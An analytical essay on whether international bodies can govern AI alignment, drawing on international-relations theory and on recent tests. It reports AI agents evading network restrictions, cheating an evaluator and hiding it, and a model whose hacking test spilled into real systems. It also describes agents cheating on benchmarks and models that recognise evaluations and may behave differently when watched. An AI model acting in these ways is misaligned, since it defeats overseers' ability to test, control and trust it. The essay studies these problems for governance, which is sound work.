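# Can intergovernmental bodies govern the technical alignment of advanced AI?

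## Alignment and the bodies that might govern it

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people intend. Companies do most of the practical work on it by training and testing their models, and some governments have begun to regulate them. Diplomats and researchers have also asked whether intergovernmental bodies could take on part of the job, as they already do for civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, noted a call for states to explore a new international institution. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems pass agreed levels of ability. Whether intergovernmental governance could work depends on what alignment means, which body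 would do the work and what it would do.

### The basic terms

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits people intend. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a train that arrives before noon and costs less than 100 euros. An aligned assistant buys such a ticket if one exists, and asks before it spends more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Because alignment concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it is capable of, an assistant too weak to read a timetable may still be well aligned.

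Misalignment differs from ordinary error. A travel assistant that confuses Tuesday with Thursday has made a mistake. It is misaligned if its developer rewarded it for completed sales and it buys tickets that nobody wanted and deletes the confirmation emails, because these actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with what the traveller intended. Common Dreams, in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, quoted a UN brief that makes the same distinction and adds that greater competence reduces ordinary mistakes but can make misalignment worse, because a more capable system pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

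The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways in which misalignment can arise. Developers may reward a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither the training record nor a test under familiar conditions would have revealed the problem, because the coin had always been in that spot.

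Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This wording comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. In the travel example, loss of control would mean that the customer cancels the order but the assistant keeps buying tickets through an account that neither the customer nor the developer can close.

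Experts disagree about how lasting a loss of control has to be to count as one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from research papers, draft laws and official documents. In the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control means that people have no clear path to regaining it, but the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act does not require that. Stix and colleagues proposed a scale instead, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. It runs from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, to "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction.

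The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in training and tests at OpenAI got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People stopped the activity, so a definition of loss of control that requires it to be irreversible excludes the episode, while a looser one might cover it. A treaty that obliged states to report loss of control would first have to settle which definition applies.

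A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. A model loses the label when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. This keeps the definition current but makes it awkward to use in law, because somebody has to measure a model before anyone knows whether a rule applies to it. A fixed threshold is easy to check but soon out of date.

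### Two questions in one word

Alignment raises the technical question of whether a system reliably pursues the goal people gave it, and the political question of whose goal that should be. Bengio and colleagues leave the political question open in their definition, where the intentions that count may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

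Suppose an airline wants its booking assistant to steer customers towards more expensive tickets. If the assistant does so consistently, it is aligned with the airline. A passenger may object, but no reliability test will support the complaint, because the assistant is working as its owner intended. In the case of the moved coin, by contrast, everyone involved agreed on the goal and the system still failed to achieve it. Engineers draw a similar distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places defining a system's purpose under one heading and checking that the system works as specified under another.

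Experiments can show whether an agent obeys an order to stop, but law and negotiation have to settle whether a chatbot should give more weight to free speech or to public order. Governments that disagree about religion or censorship may still all want to know whether a model conceals its actions from its operators. This is the best reason to think that an international body could work on technical alignment without its members first agreeing on values.

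The separation is only partial, though. Testers must know the target before they can call anything a failure, and the researchers in the coin experiment knew it because they had set it themselves. Nobody has set a target as simple as a coin for a general-purpose assistant with users in most countries. Someone has to write down which instruction takes precedence when the developer, the user and local law conflict, and that is a political choice even when it appears in a technical document. Some researchers pursue "pluralistic alignment", trying to represent and balance the conflicting preferences of different groups, but someone must still decide which groups count and how much.

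### Why the question is international

A few companies in two countries build nearly all the leading models, but those models also affect other countries. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the total. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, although their citizens and companies use them. When a developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters, anyone can download it and the developer cannot recall it. AI agents plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and Just Security, a forum on law and security, pointed out that because many of them work online, the harm may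 occur far from the company responsible. No single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is an argument for pooling reports even among governments that cooperate on little else. However, if two governments have authority over nearly all the leading companies, an agreement between them might achieve more than an organisation with 190 members. All other countries would then live under rules they had no part in writing, and each of the two governments would still want some way to check on the other.

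### Five kinds of body

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or standing process whose members are states and whose authority comes from them. Companies, scientists and campaigners often take part in its work, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that states remain the decisive actors on AI, from setting the agenda to implementing agreements. Most of what they have agreed on AI is soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. Not every body in the table below is strictly intergovernmental.

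| Kind of body | Members | Legal power | Technical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal organisations (UN, ITU, UNESCO) | 193 states in the UN, similar numbers in the other two | Treaties bind the states that join them; General Assembly resolutions on AI and ITU and UNESCO recommendations do not bind | A scientific panel of 40 outside experts; a working group of more than 40 UN entities |
| Clubs (G7, OECD) | Seven states and the EU in the G7; 38 states in the OECD | Mainly political commitments and non-binding recommendations | The G7 has no permanent secretariat; the OECD has one and maintains a database of AI incidents |
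| Supranational body (EU) | 27 states | Laws that bind member states and companies | An AI Office, which receives reports of serious incidents |
| Network of national AI institutes | Government bodies that test or study advanced models; ten founding members in 2024 | None of its own; each institute has the powers its government gives it | The institutes' own staff; the UK institute alone awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems |
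| Standards bodies (ISO) | National standards organisations, one for each country | None; a standard binds only where a law or contract makes it so | Experts whom the national members nominate |

The universal organisations have the broadest claim to speak for the world. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) deals with communications technology and UNESCO with education, science and culture. The two jointly lead the UN system's working group on AI, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). Their broad membership matters because, by a UN count that the scientific panel cites, 118 countries, most in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also means that nearly all members must accept a text before it can pass.

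Clubs are groups of selected states, such as the G7, which has seven large, rich democracies, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has a wider set of mostly rich economies. A smaller group can agree sooner. But China belongs to neither club and was not a founding member of the network of national AI institutes, so these bodies leave out one of the two countries where almost all the leading developers work.

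The European Union differs from both because its member states have delegated to it the power to make law. Natorski describes the EU's AI Act as the first legally binding international regulation of AI. Few of the leading developers are European, but a company that sells in the European market has to follow European rules wherever it is based.

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is not a UN agency, are national standards organisations such as the British Standards Institution, and several of them are private bodies. A government that wants to influence an ISO standard works through its national member or the experts that member sends. As a result, ISO standards can spread through contracts and purchasing rules without diplomats signing them, but no state has promised to obey them.

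### Five functions

Proposals for international AI institutions divide the work differently. Natorski describes a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals onto seven functions, from building scientific consensus to distributing the benefits of AI. Natorski also describes a scheme by Ho and colleagues for four separate bodies. The UN white paper groups the work into scientific research and consensus-building, setting norms and standards, monitoring and enforcement, and developing and spreading the technology. The functions that matter most for alignment are assessing the science, setting standards, testing models, verifying compliance and enforcing the rules.

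Five kinds of body could help apply a modest requirement, such as that an AI agent should stop when its operator tells it to. A scientific assessment body collects the experiments and reports how often agents fail to stop, under what conditions, and how sure researchers are. A standards body writes the requirement precisely, with a procedure for checking it and a permitted number of failures. A tester runs that procedure on a particular model. A verifier checks that the company kept its promise, for example that the model on sale is the one that passed. An enforcer can fine the company or keep the model off the market.

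Even good assessments of AI models may not be enough to set a standard. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They also report that it is still hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before compulsory safeguards are justified. More research may reduce that uncertainty, but setting a pass mark also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and scientists cannot make that decision for governments.

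Even a well-written standard does not give anyone access to a model. The UN scientific panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies being evaluated design most of the evaluation methods. Some methods require more than chatbot access. One trains a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, so outsiders can use it on a closed model only if they can access that activity.

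Testing and verification are also separate skills. A test gives a result for one model on one occasion. An agent might stop on command in each of a thousand trials, but the company may later update it or connect it to new tools, and the agent may have recognised that it was being tested. Verification means checking that a lasting commitment is being kept, so it has to continue after the test is over. The UN white paper says aviation, shipping and nuclear energy offer lessons about auditing and monitoring, but warns that AI is more decentralised than those fields.

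Expertise alone does not give a body the legal authority to enforce rules. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the scientific panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, so the panel cannot order a company to do anything. The EU has that authority, but to penalise a company for misalignment it would need a test that would stand up in court. Until such a test exists, a regulator will find it easier to penalise companies for missing documents than for badly aligned models.

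Evidence from individual countries supports the same conclusion. The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment covers national governments, not international bodies, and records which arrangements exist in public, not how well they work. Still, most of these governments had set up offices before they could check what the models do, despite having more tax revenue and stronger police powers than an international body would start with.

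## What theories of international organisation predict

Political scientists have long studied why states set up international organisations, how much authority they give them and how the organisations behave afterwards. Most of the classic work concerns tariffs, warships, refugees or oil tankers, but its explanations rest on general features of a problem, such as how many states matter, who gains from a rule and how easily a state can cheat unnoticed. Technical alignment has these features too, so the theories yield testable predictions about it.

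### Fitting the body to the problem

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) assumes that states design institutions to serve their own goals. It compares institutions on five features: who may join, which issues the institution covers, how much work a central office does, who controls decisions, and how easily members can change or suspend the rules. Its sixteen conjectures link these features to the problems that states face.

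Several of the conjectures concern uncertainty, and the remedy depends on what states are unsure about. If governments don't know whether a rival's company is secretly training a dangerous model, a central office that collects information helps them see who kept their promises. If they don't know whether a given test detects misalignment, Koremenos and colleagues expect them to pool their research but protect themselves against bad surprises with vetoes, exit rights and rules they can renegotiate. When a government suspects that a rival proposes a joint rule only to slow its competitors down, a demanding entry requirement can ease that suspicion, since a state that plans to cheat has less reason to meet it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, makes applicants bring domestic economic rules into line with its own before they join.

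The theory predicts that states will pool alignment research and keep their vetoes and review dates for as long as scientists disagree about how to measure alignment. The prediction would be wrong if states gave an international body permanent power to set binding limits by majority vote while that disagreement lasted.

Some of the conjectures conflict. Strong incentives to cheat call for a small membership, because a large group is harder to police, but disputes over who benefits call for a large one, because more members can make more trade-offs. Alignment rules probably raise both problems. A company that skips a six-week test gains six weeks on its competitors, and strict rules fall hardest on the countries where the leading companies work. Koremenos and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict by keeping the membership small and widening the agenda, so that a state that loses on one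 issue can gain on another.

An international body can leave punishment to national authorities. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, national courts punish companies, while an international inspection system checks whether governments police their own firms. This arrangement suits AI better than one in which inspectors deal only with states, because private companies build most of the leading models.

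The theory also assumes that states value future cooperation enough to give up some advantage now, and it excludes crises in which immediate incentives outweigh everything else. A government would be in such a crisis if it expected the first country with a very capable AI system to gain a permanent lead. The conjectures would then predict its behaviour poorly.

### Who gains from a standard

Two countries might both benefit from a common alignment test, but each might prefer the test its own companies already run. An agreement is on the "Pareto frontier" if no change to it would help one party without hurting another. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that states' disputes over communications were about which point on this frontier to choose, and that their interests and relative power explained the results.

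States set up no common regime for radio broadcasting across borders or for satellite observation of the Earth, where power was uneven and they disagreed on basic principles. They did agree on rules for radio frequencies, because two transmitters on the same frequency disrupt each other and no state could solve that problem alone. Those rules changed as national power changed.

If the same holds for alignment, the first international test will closely resemble one that a leading AI state or its companies already use, and states will revise it when a different state takes the lead. Researchers could check this by comparing the international text with earlier national and company procedures. A resemblance would not be conclusive, since the leading countries may simply have the people who know how to write a good test. A case in which a weaker state proposed a better test and the others rejected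 it would be stronger evidence.

Koremenos and colleagues treat technical standards as agreements that nobody has a reason to break once everyone has adopted them. This is plausible for an incident report format, because each user benefits when others use the same one, but much less plausible for a pass mark that could delay a product by months. A single alignment standard could contain both, and only the pass mark would need much enforcement.

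### Why high compliance can mislead

States obey most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties carry serious penalties. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded from this that punishment matters little. In their view, most breaches come from vague wording, weak administrations or unforeseen change, and clearer texts, technical help and openness will correct them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but disagreed that punishment matters little.

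States seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that treaties ask for little. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because an orchestra that lost them plays no more wrong notes than one in a district that kept them. The first orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

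In a simple model from Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by raising its own while the other's stay low. As the agreed cuts deepen, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but wherever states have a reason to cheat, a deeper agreement needs a heavier punishment.

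Compliance with an alignment agreement should therefore be high if it requires companies to publish safety documents that they publish anyway. It should be lower if the agreement requires them to postpone a release, unless the penalty costs more than the delay. To test this, researchers need a record of what each company did before the agreement, so that they can count only changes in behaviour.

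The historical evidence is mixed. When governments replaced the old trade regime with the WTO, they lowered barriers further and took away a losing party's power to block a ruling, which fits the theory. But several arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without providing for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would otherwise have kept. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A cheaper alignment method would help in the same way, because companies would have less to gain from ignoring a strict rule.

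A treaty's success also depends on what it regulates. From 1954 to 1978 states tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator some 20,000 dollars a day. Compliance was almost perfect. An alignment agreement might also work better if it required something that an inspector can see, such as a working shutdown control. However, separate ballast tanks remove a main source of oily water, and engineers know of no component that does the same for misalignment.

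### Handing authority to an organisation

Delegation is a grant of limited authority by states to an international body that acts for them. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney (2006) treat the states as principals and the organisation as their agent. States delegate because a specialised agent can do work that each of them would do badly alone, or because it can settle their disputes and make their promises more credible. But the agent may work less hard than it should or pursue its own aims. States limit that risk with narrow instructions, reporting duties, control over appointments and budgets, and the power to take the authority back.

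These controls work only if the states can judge what the agent does. A finance ministry can check whether an organisation paid out the right sums, but a ministry that delegates alignment testing because it lacks experts will struggle to tell a careful test report from a careless one. The theory therefore predicts that states will delegate tasks they can check easily, such as collecting incident reports, well before they let an international body certify that a model is safe. Paying a second team to repeat a sample of the tests could help states judge the results, but they would also need a way to judge the second team's work.

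Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), found a weakness in this approach. The analyst must know in advance what the agent wants. But states create these organisations and write their missions, and the theory does not explain how an organisation would come to have aims different from those of the states.

Barnett and Finnemore, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, argue that people defer to a bureaucracy because it applies impersonal rules and knows things they do not. This deference gives an organisation influence that is not written into any treaty. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee, for instance, affects the lives of thousands of people. A body that decided which AI incidents counted as loss of control would have similar influence, even if it could not fine anyone.

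The same rules and expertise can also lead an organisation to undermine its own mission. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the UN came to treat elections in troubled countries as a measure of success, and held them even where officials acknowledged that they might do harm. Staff may apply the same formula to countries with different circumstances, or make small exceptions to rules until the exceptions seem normal. Departments with different professional cultures may work against each other. An organisation may also stop learning from outside evidence, which Barnett and Finnemore think is more likely where a single profession dominates the staff and where success is hard to measure.

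An alignment body could easily meet both conditions. If no disaster happened, nobody could be sure whether its tests had worked or the models had been harmless anyway. Models might also keep passing a test after they had begun to recognise it. The theory predicts that an insulated international body will keep its established tests long after researchers have shown that they no longer work. Observers could test this by measuring the delay and comparing it with the delay at national AI institutes that face more outside criticism. Barnett and Finnemore present these failures as tendencies. They knew of no study of how exceptions become routine in international organisations, so this part of the theory began with little evidence.

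### Experts who persuade governments

Theories of bargaining mostly assume that governments know what they want. Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, looked at problems so technical that governments do not know what they want. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a policy aim. Officials who face an unfamiliar problem ask such experts for advice. If the experts in several countries belong to the same network, the governments get similar advice and their positions move closer together. The effect lasts longer when some of the experts take posts in ministries and international offices.

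On this account, the positions of governments that consult the same community of alignment researchers should converge after the researchers agree, even if the governments' economic interests differ. If their positions instead follow their companies' market shares, Krasner's explanation is better.

Alignment researchers only partly meet one of the conditions, because they share many concerns but still dispute what would prove that a model is misaligned or safe. Many also work for companies that the rules would bind, which gives sceptical officials a reason to discount their advice. Expert agreement also does not guarantee demanding rules. Many scholars credited an expert community with the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution. According to Downs and colleagues, the plan achieved consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

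### Two different public goods

Nobody can withhold the benefits of a public good from others, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful attempt protects everybody. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because if the disease survives in one country, it can spread again to the others.

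Finding an alignment method is mostly a best-shot good. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to make AI systems respect their operators' limits and publishes it, nobody else has to discover it. This takes money, skilled researchers, access to advanced models and a promise to publish, all of which a few countries could supply. Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation reaches a similar view for different reasons in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. Nabil suggests that an AI safety research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might work better as a project of like-minded, technologically advanced countries than as a UN body.

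In a small research club, each member may wait for the others to pay, and a company that finds a good method may keep it secret because reliable products sell better. A secret method would not be a public good, so the club would have to agree on rules for publication and patents before the research started. It would have much less need for inspectors.

Avoiding loss of control is closer to a weakest-link good. If one careless developer releases a system that nobody can stop, the others' care may not help. The institution must therefore include every state that has a developer capable of building such a system. Members that lack the skill to comply need training and free tools, while those that can comply but prefer not to need an incentive or a penalty. All members will want to know that the rest are complying, so verification matters far more here than in research.

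The label fits imperfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 34 per cent. If three of them adopt a method that cuts their own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 13 per cent. If the fourth also adopts it, the total falls to about 4 per cent. Partial membership is therefore worth having, even though the missing developer accounts for most of the remaining risk.

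The two goods also affect each other. A discovery protects people only where developers use it. If the method is cheap and makes models more useful, most companies will adopt it without a treaty. If it slows models down or makes them less capable, the control problem will still need an agreement with penalties, even though the research club has succeeded. One organisation could do both jobs, but a membership small enough for efficient research may leave out a state that the control agreement needs.

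### A vote on strictness, for illustration

Five imaginary states are choosing how strict an alignment rule should be. Their preferred levels are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and having no rule counts as 0. Each state accepts any rule that is at least as close to its preferred level as 0 is.

Under unanimity, the strictest possible rule is 2. The first state prefers 1, which is as far from 2 as it is from no rule, so it refuses anything stricter. Under majority voting, the states choose 5, because three of the five prefer it to any lower rule and three prefer it to any higher one. But 5 is four steps from the first state's preferred level and no rule is only one step away, so that state leaves if it is free to.

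Now suppose the first state holds 75 per cent of the computing power used for advanced AI. One crude way to compare the results is to multiply the rule's strictness by the share of computing power it covers.

| Rule | States that apply it | Computing power covered | Strictness multiplied by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, by unanimity | All five | 100% | 2.00 |
| 5, by majority | Four | 25% | 1.25 |
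| 6, the strictest that the remaining four all accept | Four | 25% | 1.50 |
| 5, with compensation for the first state | All five | 100% | 5.00 |

The weak rule does better than the strict one because the strict one leaves out most of the computing power. This depends on the first state's share of that power. At 60 per cent the two rules are equal, and below that the majority's strict rule does better on this measure. Voting rules therefore matter less than they seem to when a powerful member can leave, as Koremenos and colleagues also argue about majority voting.

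Compensation could change the outcome. If each step away from a state's preferred level makes that state one unit worse off, a rule of 5 leaves the first state three units worse off than either no rule or a rule of 2. Moving from a rule of 2 to a rule of 5 also makes the second state one unit worse off, but it makes each of the three strictest states three units better off. Those three could give the first two states four units in compensation and still keep five of the nine units they gained.

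Real bargaining would be harder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, but here the reluctant state already leads in the technology, so the others would have to offer something else, such as market access or security concessions. The reluctant state would also have a reason to exaggerate its reluctance to get more in return.

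If the risk were purely weakest-link, the least careful developer would determine everyone's safety, and multiplication would be the wrong way to compare the rules. The majority's rule would score 0 if the absent state had enough computing power to build a dangerous system, even if that was only 10 per cent of the total. The unanimous rule would score 2. But if safety required a strictness of at least 4, the unanimous rule would fail too, and its full membership would make the failure harder to see. The states would then need to use compensation or pressure to bring all five under a stricter rule.

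### One central body or many

Scholars disagree about whether one central organisation should govern AI or states should divide the work among several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from earlier international regimes and finds serious arguments on both sides.

The best argument for a central body with wide authority is that it limits forum shopping, in which strong states and companies choose whichever organisation suits them. The countries that produce most patents did this when they moved intellectual property from the UN's specialised organisation to the WTO, which offered better enforcement. A single body also costs less to attend than several, which matters to a government that can spare only two diplomats for AI. Separate initiatives have not become coordinated on their own, either. Natorski cites a UN advisory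 body that acknowledged hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles for AI in 2024 but found no comprehensive global framework to coordinate them.

The best argument for several bodies is that a central one may be slow and may lock in a bad design. Founding decisions are hard to undo. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Japan and Germany still had no permanent seats on the UN Security Council more than half a century after its founders excluded them. An AI organisation might write its first test into a treaty and spend ten years trying to replace it, while several smaller bodies could try different tests and drop the poor ones. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, as the five imaginary states did.

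Nabil adds that AI causes different problems in different fields. Autonomous weapons concern arms control, facial recognition concerns human rights, and unequal access to AI concerns economic development. Existing UN agencies could handle each problem within their own fields, and states would agree more easily on specific questions. But Nabil notes that even on the specific question of autonomous weapons, several states with large armed forces voted against a non-binding resolution in 2023 or abstained.

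The fact that AI is used in many different fields is a persuasive argument against a single agency for all of AI, but a weaker one against a body for alignment alone, because the same model may write software, advise patients and operate a company's accounts. If that model hides its actions from its operators, separate agencies for health and finance would each have to discover the same fault. Definitions, incident reports and basic test methods would benefit from being handled in one place, while research benefits from several teams that can prove one another wrong. States could combine the two approaches by placing smaller agreements within a broader set of rules, as the negotiators of the North American Free Trade Agreement did when they kept it consistent with world trade rules. Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and thought that a badly designed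 central body could be worse.

### What theory cannot settle

The theories rely on estimates of costs and benefits that must come from elsewhere. They can show how states might respond to a weakest-link danger, but they cannot establish how likely loss of control is, how many developers could cause it or whether a given rule would make it less likely. In the example of the five states, the outcome depends on what a strictness of 2 achieves in practice, which only technical research can determine.

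Theory also doesn't settle whether an international body should have a small or a broad membership. Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime may achieve more if it admits only states that will rarely need to break its rules, but they say they do not know whether states must choose between deep cooperation and broad membership. For alignment, the number of members may matter less than whether they include every country with a leading developer.

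Most of these theories predict a weak first agreement, so later changes would be better evidence of which theory is right. If states strengthened the rules after scientists agreed on a measure, that would support Haas and the conjectures about uncertainty. If states revised the rules after a different country came to lead the industry, that would support Krasner. If compliance rose only after penalties increased, that would support Downs and colleagues.

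Finally, these theories deal with states that may deceive one another, and they are less useful when the regulated object itself responds to inspection. A tanker has the same tanks after the inspector leaves, but an AI model with evaluation awareness can recognise that it is being tested and may behave differently at other times. The agreement could therefore fail even if every government complied in good faith.

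## Whether alignment can be measured well enough to set a standard

Before an international body can hold anyone to an alignment standard, someone has to write a test for it. Fire door testing is a simple example. A laboratory mounts a door in a furnace, raises the temperature along a set curve and measures the property that matters, which is how long the door holds back the fire. A 30-minute door has to last 30 minutes. A second laboratory that follows the same procedure should get nearly the same time, and the result also covers later doors that the factory makes to the same design.

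An alignment standard requires a defined property, a test that tracks it, a pass mark, results that different laboratories can reproduce, and validity for the next model. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers made the most progress on defining the property, but only for narrow kinds of misbehaviour such as cheating on a task.

### Defining the failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment by intentions and limits, so a tester still has to decide which limits count and what counts as a breach. An incident in AISI's own tests shows that these decisions can be difficult.

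In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, by asking it to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

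Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the task in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

An agent that honestly believes real people are characters in a simulation has made an ordinary mistake. If it reaches that conclusion because doing so lets it finish its task, it is closer to being misaligned. A standard that depended on this difference would require testers to establish what a model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This approach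 makes alignment failures easier to observe, but it will sometimes count honest confusion as a failure.

A narrower definition is easier to apply. For *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built test environments with three parts: an assignment that makes clear the agent should do its own work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and a specified action that counts as cheating. In one environment, the agent has to work out from visual evidence where a photographer stood, but it can also access a file with the coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices it.

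Two testers could apply that rule and usually agree. But it covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of, and Phan and colleagues warn that a low score does not show that an agent is honest. The definition also depends on the setting. Looking up an existing proof may be what an ordinary customer wants, but it is cheating in a job interview. CheatBench mostly leaves such expectations to common sense, because an explicit ban would signal to the agent that somebody is checking. An international standard would have to spell out more of these expectations, since customs about help at work differ between countries.

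### Tests that models recognise

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, an early version of the model raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

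A little arithmetic shows why this matters for a standard. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *r* its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and *u* its rate when it does not. The rate that the tester observes is then

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Suppose a model recognises 96 per cent of tests as tests, never misbehaves when it recognises one, and misbehaves in a quarter of all other situations. The tester would see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of tests (25 per cent of the 4 per cent that go unrecognised). Customers could see it at up to 25 times the rate on the model's certificate.

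The real figures may be far less alarming. A model that mentions the possibility of a test may not be convinced that it is being tested, and awareness distorts the results only if it changes the model's behaviour. If *r* and *u* are equal, the test is accurate however often the model recognises it.

Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less often in runs where they expressed suspicion that the task was a test of their honesty.

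The two results may be compatible, because what a model writes is a poor guide to what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that AISI found the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. If the agents in CheatBench were similar, many of those that expressed no suspicion had also recognised the test, and the comparison would reveal little about the effect. For its own audits, Anthropic's researchers chose transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but they warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

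Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

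A standard would need that missing estimate most. Testers can try to get closer to it by making tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from transcripts of real work inside the company. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 risk report acknowledges that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Testers can also suppress or add awareness inside the model and compare the results, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described. This gives a more direct answer, but it requires access to the model's internal activity.

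### What a model writes about its reasoning

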